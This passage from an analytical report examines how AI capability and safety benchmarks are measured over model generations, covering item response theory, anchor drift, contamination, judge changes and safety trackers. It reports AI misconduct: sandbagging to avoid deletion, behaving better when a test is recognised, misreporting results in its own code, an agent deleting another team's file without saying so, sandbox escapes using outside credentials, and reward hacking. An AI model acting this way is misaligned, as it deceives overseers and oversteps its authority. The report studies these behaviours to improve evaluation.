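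The two studies reach different conclusions about HarmBench, perhaps because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on about twice as many models and measured a different kind of success. Both find that adaptive selection helps most when very few items are used. A random sample represents the whole benchmark, so its score approaches the full score as the sample grows. An adaptive test concentrates on items near the model's level, which gives a good estimate of θ but an uneven sample of the benchmark.

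### What selection can't supply

Apart from Hofmann and colleagues' comparison with a second benchmark, success in these studies mostly means that a short test reproduces the full test's result. If the full benchmark has a ceiling, a perfect short version has the same ceiling. Li and colleagues discarded items that models answered correctly more than 95% of the time, which makes testing faster but adds no harder items.

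Adaptive selection can only choose from the items in the pool, and even the best of them may be too easy for a strong model. The hardest items in the earlier pool have a difficulty of 3. A model with a θ of 5 would pass 98% of them, and fifty of them would estimate its θ with a standard error of 0.53, compared with 0.14 for fifty items at difficulty 5.

Items that no model has solved don't fix this problem, because their difficulty is unknown. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the calibration effectively gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the calibration models will quickly reach these items, but the test has no estimate of which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the item parameters regularly with new results.

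The variety of items matters too. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adaptive test drawing on nearly 5,000 AIR-Bench items reached 95% reliability with about 31 of them. The test did worse when it could choose from only 1% of the pool.

Adaptive testing can still greatly reduce the amount of testing needed to track progress over a long period. Adding a thousand very hard items to an ordinary benchmark means running every weak model on a thousand more items that it will fail, whereas an adaptive test rarely gives those items to weak models. Evaluators can therefore use one pool of items for many generations of models, as long as they keep adding harder ones.

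### How to renew a pool

To renew a pool, evaluators have to write or generate harder items and calibrate them. They also keep some old items as anchors, which tie the new calibration to the old scale, and check whether the anchors have drifted. Duolingo does this routinely for its English test. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generates the test's items and a statistical model predicts their properties from their content so that they can be used early. In the year of data studied, each quarter had tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers.

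Each quarterly calibration has its own zero and unit, so the results need a conversion to the reference scale:

θ(reference) = A × θ(new) + B

Jewsbury and colleagues first make a rough link and remove the tenth of the anchor items that fit it worst, repeating this up to five times. They then choose A and B so that the curves of the remaining anchors match as closely as possible on the two scales. The combined results closely matched a single fit to all the data, with a correlation of 0.998 for item difficulty. This shows that calibrating each quarter separately loses little, but the comparison can't reveal a change that affects all the anchors alike.

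Anchor items can leak into training data and become easier for newer models, which is a serious risk for AI benchmarks. Suppose the newest models are truly 1 logit above the old average, and evaluators set the zero of the new scale at the new average. Every sound anchor then comes out 1 logit easier than before, so the evaluators add 1 to convert new results to the old scale. If one of five anchors has leaked and comes out 3 logits easier, the average shift is 1.4, which creates 0.4 logits of false progress. A drift check would probably remove that anchor because it differs from the others. But if all five have leaked and come out 3 logits easier, none stands out, and the link adds 2 logits of false progress.

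*CurveShift* (2026) describes a check for a more selective kind of drift, in which newer models do better on hard items than their overall ability predicts. The check would not detect an advantage that is equal across all items. To detect that, evaluators need some anchor items that have stayed secret, or new items written to the same specification as the old ones.

Writing items is also slow and expensive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites the cost of constructing and verifying tasks as one reason continual updates struggle to keep up with leading models. Predicting an item's difficulty from its content would save some of this work, and for school reading questions such predictions correlate at 0.77 with measured difficulty. But Truong and colleagues note that nobody has tested this approach on more complex tasks such as multi-step reasoning or interactive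 work, the kinds of items leading models still fail.

### How far an anchor can reach

A single anchor can't measure both an old model and a much stronger new one well, because an item easy enough for the old model reveals little about the new one. The best compromise is an anchor whose difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, but it becomes less useful as the gap between them grows. The table gives the number of anchors needed to measure both models with a standard error of 0.2, assuming that every anchor has a discrimination of 1 and that evaluators know its difficulty exactly.

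| Distance between old and new model (logits) | Old model passes | New model passes | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 127 |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 238 |
| 6 | 5% | 95% | 553 |
| 8 | 2% | 98% | 1,415 |

A chain of anchor items can link distant model generations without comparing them directly. Four links of 2 logits each cover the same range as one link of 8, and each link needs only items that suit two neighbouring generations. But errors in the links can accumulate, as they do when schools link tests across grades. If the four errors are equal in size, the total error is twice that of a single link when they are independent, and four times when they are all in the same direction, which can happen if each set of anchor items partly leaks.

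Evaluators can also use old models as anchors, provided those models pass some of the new items. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) does this with benchmark results for 733 model versions. For example, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 benchmarks that date from 2024 to 2026. The method assumes that a version's capability never changes, so when a developer redirects a model name to updated software, evaluators must count it as a new version.

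Linking an old test to a new one through only a few models can give the wrong rate of progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's time-horizon test using the seven models that had taken both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one (interval 1.02 to 1.39). A link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, based on six models, had a slope of 0.98 on the log-odds scale (interval 0.79 to 1.16). Groups this small can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 models, although fewer might be enough if evaluators chose models from across the old test's score range.

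### Safety items and stronger attackers

The difficulty of refusing a harmful request depends on the skill of the person making it, whereas a mathematics problem is equally hard whoever asks it. An attacker can make an item harder without changing its harmful goal by disguising the request, spreading it over a long conversation or using a newly discovered trick.

In this made-up example, a new attack makes the same requests 2 logits harder to refuse, while a new model is 1 logit safer than the old one.

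| | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model refuses | 95% | 73% |
| New model refuses | 98% | 88% |

The full table shows that the new model is 1 logit better against both old and new attacks, and that the attacks have become 2 logits stronger. Testing each model only with the attacks of its time would show refusals falling from 95% to 88%, which would make the newer model look less safe. The old attacks alone would show almost no change, because that test is close to its ceiling.

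Old models are therefore especially useful as anchors for safety, if evaluators can still run them with their original safeguards. This separation also assumes that a new attack makes refusal harder by the same amount for every model. If an attack works on one developer's models but fails on another's, it has no single difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested.

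Whether a trend should use fixed or current attacks depends on the question. Fixed attacks show whether developers have made models more resistant to known methods, although developers may train specifically against those attacks. Current attacks better indicate the risk to the public, but that risk can rise even if models become more robust. A chart that switches from fixed to current attacks partway through mixes the two measures and can show a false decline in safety.

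Harder safety items can also have less certain right answers. A borderline medical or security request may be hard because models get it wrong, or because reasonable people disagree about whether to answer it. Truong and colleagues leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap because the correct response can depend on context and values. An item is a poor choice for extending a scale if experts can't agree on its answer.

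Another model often judges the answers to open-ended safety items, so changing the judge can change the scores too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly having the current judge re-score a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The examples and the human scores never change, so any shift must come from the judge.

### Learning from solved tasks

If harder items are not available, evaluators can try to learn more from items that models already pass. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested whether transcripts (full records of a model's work) reveal how capable the model is. The study used past models to recreate saturation in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, an item counted as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to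 saturated items to predict each new model's θ on the remaining, harder items.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever solution comes first. Comparisons between older models of known capability show how strongly the judge responds to a difference in θ. If k is that sensitivity, comparing a new model with an older one gives the estimate

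θ(new) = θ(old) + log-odds of the judge preferring the new model / k

For example, if the log-odds are 1 and k is 0.8, the new model is 1.25 units above the older one. The method averages these estimates over many comparisons and gives more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more reliable.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, which lowers the typical error from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The average squared error was 1.01 when a judge rated one solution at a time and 0.86 with simple features such as length. In coding, pairwise judging also worked for six commercial models whose reasoning was hidden.

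The 5.3-fold figure makes the method look better than it is, however, because the baseline was weak. It assigned every new model the average θ of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to predicting no progress. By the study's estimates, the average coding ability of the selected models rose by about 1.2 units from the first half of 2025 to the second, and by 1.0 in the next half-year. Extending the previous trend would have been a tougher test. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

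Pairwise judging failed on mathematics when the first reasoning models entered the study in early 2025. Its average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for the three others. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low because the older models provided no examples of how reasoning models worked. Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. A method that fails when a new kind of model appears is poorly suited to detecting an acceleration, since such models may cause one.

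Judges may also reward the appearance of ability. In one physics example, the judge preferred a solution for its explicit derivation but overlooked a mistake in it. If developers trained models to write longer derivations, the estimates might rise without any gain in capability.

Transcripts can keep a benchmark useful for longer, but evaluators still need harder items. The method requires older models with known ability (θ), and the study measured θ on items that not all of those models had solved. Applying the method to safety would require the same kind of data, including tests that some of the safest older models still failed.

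## Do test items mean the same thing for each generation of models?

Item response theory, linked benchmarks and adaptive tests all assume that two models with the same trait level have the same chance of passing an item, even if developers built them years apart. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. For generations of AI models, it is

P(pass | θ, generation) = P(pass | θ)

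where the vertical bar means "given". Once we know a model's trait level, its generation should add nothing to our prediction. An item that breaks this condition has differential item functioning (DIF). A higher pass rate among newer models isn't DIF by itself, because those models may really have more of the trait. DIF means that older and newer models with equal θ still pass at different rates.

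In this made-up example, every item on a safety test has a difficulty of 0 and every generation has a safety trait of 0, so all the models behave safely in half of such situations. Newer models recognise the test more often, and a model that recognises it behaves as if its trait were 2.

| Generation | Tests recognised | Test score | Apparent trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 0.4 |
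| 3 | 50% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 75% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 88% | 2.0 |

In ordinary use, the fifth generation still behaves safely only half the time. But an analyst who assumes invariance will report 2 logits of progress in safety. If capability really rose by 0.5 logits a generation, safety would appear to have kept pace.

If β is the amount by which such effects shift a generation's results, the apparent growth from one generation to the next is

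(θ₂ − θ₁) + (β₂ − β₁)

A biased test can still give a correct trend if the shift stays the same across generations, because it cancels out. The gap between capability and safety is also correct if both shifts grow by the same number of logits, but not if one grows faster.

### The parallel with rising IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Psychologists have long debated whether people became more intelligent or only better at the tests.

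Testing for measurement invariance is one way to examine whether test items mean the same thing for each generation of models. The subtests of an intelligence test depend on general ability to different degrees. If a rise in general ability explains the whole trend, each subtest's score should rise in proportion to how strongly it depends on that ability. For example, two subtests that depend on it equally should show equal gains. If one gains 9 points and the other 2, no single increase in general ability can explain both gains.

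In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004), Wicherts and colleagues tested five sets of data from different cohorts for measurement invariance and rejected it in all five. The gains in scores therefore did not come only from the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. Those abilities may still have increased, alongside other changes such as greater familiarity with tests.

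The same check would work on AI safety benchmarks. If a new generation gained 2 logits on HarmBench and nothing on the nearly interchangeable SORRY-Bench, a change in its safety trait would be unlikely to explain the difference. But the check can't detect a shift that affects all the tests in proportion, because the answers would look exactly like those of a safer model.

### Test questions in training data

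A model can pass items it saw in training without having the ability they test. If it has memorised a share m of the items and would otherwise pass each item with probability P, its expected score is m + (1 − m)P. Memorising 20% of a test raises a score of 50% to 60%, but a score of 95% only to 96%. Contamination is therefore hard to see in scores near the ceiling, although the increase from 95% to 96% still adds 0.23 logits of false progress.

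Keeping some items private reduces the risk. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the contest's organisers publish top scores only for tasks they have held back, to limit contamination and overfitting. Private items also make it possible to measure the problem, if evaluators test older and newer models on both sets:

| | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 58% |
| New model | 90% | 80% |

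In this made-up case, the new model gains 1.8 logits on the public items and 1.1 on the private ones, so about two fifths of the public gain does not carry over to unseen items. A constant difference in difficulty, such as the public items always having been slightly easier, would not make one gain larger than the other.

Contamination makes the capability trend too steep, because newer models' training data includes more of the old test items. Safety trends also become too steep when a developer trains a model to decline the exact prompts in a public refusal test. On tests of dangerous knowledge, contamination has the opposite effect, because each memorised answer makes the model look less safe. If evaluators keep their capability items secret but reuse public safety items, the two trends can be biased by different amounts, and safety will appear to catch up with capability.

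### Recognition of evaluations

Recent models often consider that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave as usual even if it does believe it.

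How often models mention being tested can be a misleading guide to how often they recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Over the same update, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned them less.

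Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a judge that rates whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge rated that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. If awareness had turned a failure into a pass in all of those transcripts, it would have added 11 points to the apparent improvement between the two models. Cheema finds that Anthropic published neither the size nor the direction of the effect, so it could be far smaller or even negative.

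Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being evaluated are more informative. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This effect makes safety scores too high, and it makes the safety trend too steep if newer models recognise more tests.

A small experiment shows that the effect can differ between neighbouring generations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

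| Cheating rate | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The newer model cheated less in both versions, but the line doubled the apparent improvement, or nearly tripled it when measured in log-odds. This is an example of differential item functioning (DIF), though the result comes from a single task and peralice calls the work very tentative.

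OpenAI found a bias in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Matching situations this way is difficult, so the tests may have been harder. But in a separate experiment, telling models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their scores, while telling them its correct objective raised their scores substantially and telling them a wrong one lowered them.

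These results are compatible if the effect of recognising a test depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Suppose guessing the purpose correctly adds 2 logits to apparent safety and guessing wrongly subtracts 1. For a model that guesses correctly a third of the time, these effects cancel out on average. If its successor guesses correctly two thirds of the time, its safety will appear to rise by 1 logit, even if neither its actual safety nor the rate at which it recognises tests has changed. More capable models are probably better at guessing a test's purpose, so this bias may well grow with capability.

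Whether models recognize a test matters less when it measures capability, as long as they do their best. But IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Such underperformance, known as sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it also makes the model look safer than it is, and both errors make the gap between capability and safety look smaller.

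One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses real conversations, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how people would use a new model. This should make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, but ordinary conversations contain few examples of the rarest and most serious misuse, so evaluators would still need artificial tests for it.

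### Changes of judge

Safety tests depend more on judges than mathematics tests do, because a computer can check a number more easily than it can decide whether a reply is harmful. If a judge credits a share h of the truly safe replies and a share f of the unsafe ones, the recorded safety score is

hP + f(1 − P)

where P is the true share of safe replies. Evaluators can change h and f by switching judges partway through a trend. But h and f can also change when the judge stays the same, because newer models write differently. For example, suppose an old and a new model both decline 90% of harmful requests, and a judge that searches for set phrases never credits an unsafe reply. If it recognises 98% of the old model's refusals but only 85% of the new model's, which use less familiar wording, the score drops from 88% to 77%.

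Newer models can also hide failures better. When peralice looked through runs that graders had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations at first made the graders seem wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A judge that trusted such explanations would overstate how much safety improves from one generation to the next. Judges can misread capability too, as the transcript judges did when the first reasoning models appeared.

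Re-scoring a fixed set of old replies can't show whether the judge applies a different standard to a new model's replies, so people also need to score a fresh sample of replies from each generation.

Some judges are also very sensitive to wording. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to TruthfulQA more than once from the same models, the typical model got a different mark on 25% of the items. The judge measures how similar an answer is to reference answers, so a small change in phrasing can push the answer across the threshold. This mostly adds noise, but if a new generation of models writes in a different style, many answers could cross the threshold in the same direction.

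### Changes of tools and effort

According to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Faisal also reports the 100% score. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% and 62.7%. The apparent progress depends on which scores one compares, since the gain is 0.1 points with the adapted setup and 7.6 points with the standard one.

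| Setup for GPT-6 Astra | Setup for GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | +7.6 points |
| Adapted | Adapted | +0.1 points |
| Standard | Adapted | +37.3 points |
| Adapted | Standard | −29.6 points |

The adapted setup is at its ceiling and can't show progress, while mixing the setups produces either a huge advance or a collapse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a real case of mixing, in which a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Only the older model's score came from the standard setup. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that model did much better once it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. Tripling 7.8% still gives less than 25%, so the newer model made a large advance,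 though smaller than the 92 points in the mixed comparison.

Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. With the standard setup, ARC Prize recorded scores for GPT-6 Astra from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, but the model did better with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort. With the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even without reasoning, 34 points more than with the standard setup at maximum effort.

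ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups because the standard one compares all models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Using the standard setup throughout a trend avoids the mistakes in the table, but it does not guarantee invariance. If developers increasingly train models to rely on retained reasoning, an interface that removes it will hold newer models back more than older ones, and the capability trend will be too shallow. Giving only the newer models better tools makes the trend too steep.

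Longer runs give an agent more chances to act unsafely. If steps are independent, an agent that oversteps its authority on 0.1% of them will do so at least once in about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Giving newer agents longer tasks can therefore make safety appear to decline while capability appears to rise sharply. Testing newer models with their production safeguards and older ones without them would bias the safety trend upwards.

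### Detecting unusual patterns of answers

Person-fit statistics compare a model's individual answers with those expected at its estimated trait level. Suppose a model at that level has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. It then has an 81% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1% chance of passing only the hard one. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second suggests that something other than the trait affected the answers.

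Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on HarmBench by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, and others only for one kind of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. With a cutoff that falsely flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check detected 80–100% of the selective distortions, depending on the prompt's wording, but only 35% of those applied to every item. Adding a comparison with each model's past trait estimate raised detection to 94–97% for every kind of distortion.

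Person-fit statistics are best at detecting selective distortions, which matter least for a trend. These raised apparent safety by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, while uniform distortions raised it by a median of 1.69. A model that is more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher trait level. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the model with its own past estimates if they have already tested it in its normal state. A new generation has no past estimates, and comparing it with its predecessor can't separate a false improvement from a real one.

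False alarms also limit what a flag can prove. If 5% of models distort their answers selectively, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models will flag 45 distorting models and 95 ordinary ones out of every 1,000. Only about a third of the flags would be correct. The study's models distorted their answers because a prompt told them to, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect such cases to be easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour. On a saturated test, a model that passes everything has no unexpected failures to find.

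### Why old item values may not fit new models

An item's estimated difficulty depends on the models used to calibrate it. Long multiplication may be difficult for models that work only in text, but easy for later models that can run code. Suppose a set of multiplication items has a difficulty of 2 for the old models and −1 for the new ones. A new model with a θ of 2 will pass about 95% of them. An analyst who uses the old difficulties will estimate its θ as 5, 3 logits too high. An adaptive test that uses the old difficulties would produce a similar error and then select the wrong items for the rest of the test.

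An item's discrimination, or how well it separates models, can also change. A crude harmful request may separate old models well because only the safer ones decline it. Once nearly every model has learned to decline such requests, passing the item is weak evidence of how safe a model is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore warn that future models will need their own calibration.

Evaluators can look for such changes by estimating each item's difficulty separately for old and new models, putting the estimates on a common scale and comparing them. This comparison has little statistical power because there are few AI models. With 25 models per generation that each have about an even chance of passing an item, its difficulty has to shift by about 1.1 logits to be statistically significant, even if every model's θ is known exactly. With 1,000 test-takers per group, as in many human tests,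 0.18 logits is enough. If the models pass the item 95% of the time, the shift has to be about 2.5 logits with 25 models per generation.

Testing groups of items together is more practical. Evaluators could compare all the public items with all the private ones, or items that code can solve with those it can't. They still need anchor items whose difficulty has not changed, and they can't identify these from the answers alone. The data would fit equally well whether only the multiplication items became 3 logits easier or only the other items became 3 logits harder. To tell which happened, evaluators need knowledge from outside the test, such as the fact that the new models can run code.

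## What do current capability and safety records show?

Several organisations publish safety results for many AI models, but most of these series are new and their methods are still changing. The largest is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, whose test items the firm keeps private. Coverage is uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

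Two of the benchmarks test the safeguards that should stop a model from helping with chemical or biological weapons. They report the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt for each of 54 models. Another benchmark covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and has results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

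Gray Swan runs the same items on models from every developer, so its results are better suited than most to comparing generations. However, its test of indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) is already at version 2.0, and the firm is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to developers.

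Gray Swan has also run public contests since September 2024 in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures are comparable within one contest, but comparisons across contests are less reliable because the attackers and their methods change along with the models.

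The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on the institute's own tests of more than 30 models since late 2023. It covers both capabilities and safeguards, but it describes trends across the field, so readers can't use it to follow one developer's models from release to release.

Developers' system cards go back further but vary much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had published by mid-2025. Anthropic had written 29 pages on alignment alone, while another company's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations. The contents also change from card to card. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) notes several biology tests he had not seen before, including one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments.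 As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains, a developer that calls a model safer than its predecessor means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". If the set has changed, the two scores may not be comparable.

Other series are too short to show much of a trend. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one from Artificial Analysis and began on 1 December 2026. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, began with the third quarter of 2025 and tracks models from 15 developers in four areas of risk.

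A model's scores can change after its release, so the date of a measurement matters as well as the model. BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model that was already on the market went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, an increase of 0.8 logits. A chart with one point per model would miss this change or attribute it to the wrong release.

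### Three Claude models compared

Scores on the tracker's reward-hacking test are published for three recent Anthropic models: Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and the newer Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The table shows the log-odds that a run is free of cheating, so higher is better.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Log-odds of not cheating | Rank among 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 14.1% | 1.8 | Between 9th and 12th |
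| Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.2 | Tied for 5th |
| Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 3.2 | Tied for 5th |

From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, good conduct rose by 10 percentage points, or 1.3 in log-odds, and the model moved up at least four places. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8% cheating. In log-odds of good conduct, that is 4.4 to 2.5, a range wider than the whole improvement. But even 7.8% is well below Opus 5's 14.1%. If the error in Opus 5's score is larger than the error in Opus 5.5's by the amount ordinary sampling theory predicts, the difference between the two models is about three times its standard error. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

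The best common measure of capability is Epoch AI's index, on which Opus 5 and Fable 5 were nearly level in September 2026. Fable 5.2 came out later, so its position has to be projected. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 22 points a year, a pace that would add about 7 points in four months. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 7 points would be a substantial advance.

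Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5.5, whether the results are compared in points, log-odds or rank. Fable 5.2 is also very likely more capable than Opus 5, since the earlier Fable 5 already matched Opus 5. So models have become more capable and cheated less often since July.

Claims about the size of the improvement are less robust because they depend on the scale used. On the same test, two Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, had cheating rates of 18.6% and 8.0%. The difference between them is larger than the Claude improvement in percentage points (10.6 against 10.0) but smaller in log-odds (1.0 against 1.3). Rank doesn't resolve this, because the number of places between two models depends on which other models Gray Swan tested. Opus 5.5 would also lose its fifth place if a few better models came out, even if its behavior stayed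 the same.

The scores can't show whether safety rose faster than capability. A gain of seven index points can't be compared with a gain of ten percentage points, because the index's unit is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had made the unit half as large, the same capability gain would be about 14 points. Good conduct in 25 scenarios is also not a measure of safety in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks, and the tracker's rankings also differ between benchmarks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lead at avoiding reward hacking, while Google's newest models are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection.

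### How the number of attempts changes a safeguard's score

The tracker's misuse figures have a further choice built into them. A safeguard that usually holds against one attack may not hold against a patient attacker. On the chemical-weapons test, an attack succeeds within one attempt 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

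1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4 |
| 10 | 13% | 44% | 31 |
| 50 | 51% | 95% | 44 |
| 200 | 94% | 100% | 6 |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a trick that has failed once will often fail again, while an attacker who learns from failures may improve. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found the misuse safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The same model leads in every row of the calculation, but the size of its lead depends on the number of attempts. Comparing two generations of one developer's models would raise the same problem. An improvement from 5.7% to 1.4% would look small with one attempt, very large with 50 and small again with 200.

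A rate as low as 1.4% is good for a chatbot that blocks an account after a few suspicious requests, but it is much less reassuring if an attacker can open new accounts and automate thousands of attempts.

### Anthropic's sandbox test

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to cut them off from other systems. Its testers weaken the sandbox and count the scenarios in which a model uses credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security reported the latest results in November 2026.

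| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Log-odds of staying inside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 3.4 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 3.4 |

Mythos 5.2 went outside about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, an improvement of 36 percentage points, or 3.0 logits, and the best rate of the three. Sampling error could not plausibly explain a difference that large unless the test had only a handful of scenarios.

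The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, 0.2 points or 0.06 logits, is very weak evidence that their safety differs. With 1,000 independent scenarios per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, four times the difference. Each model would need about 60,000 scenarios for a difference of this size to be statistically significant. Because both models are near the ceiling, the test can't show whether Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5 or whether progress has stopped.

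A small bias could also reverse the order of Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2's outputs express suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. If that suspicion lowered its rate by a tenth, the rate would be 3.4% without it, slightly worse than Opus 5.5's 3.3%. The same bias would barely affect the comparison with Mythos 5.

### METR's reviews

In late 2026, METR reviewed both how fast Anthropic's capabilities were improving and how much risk its models posed. For its November assessment of research speed, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the headline:

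| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier capabilities may have been higher than its scores suggested, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

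Much of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it includes no matching measurement of safety. Readers can't divide METR's factor of two by a rate of safety growth, because METR didn't estimate that rate.

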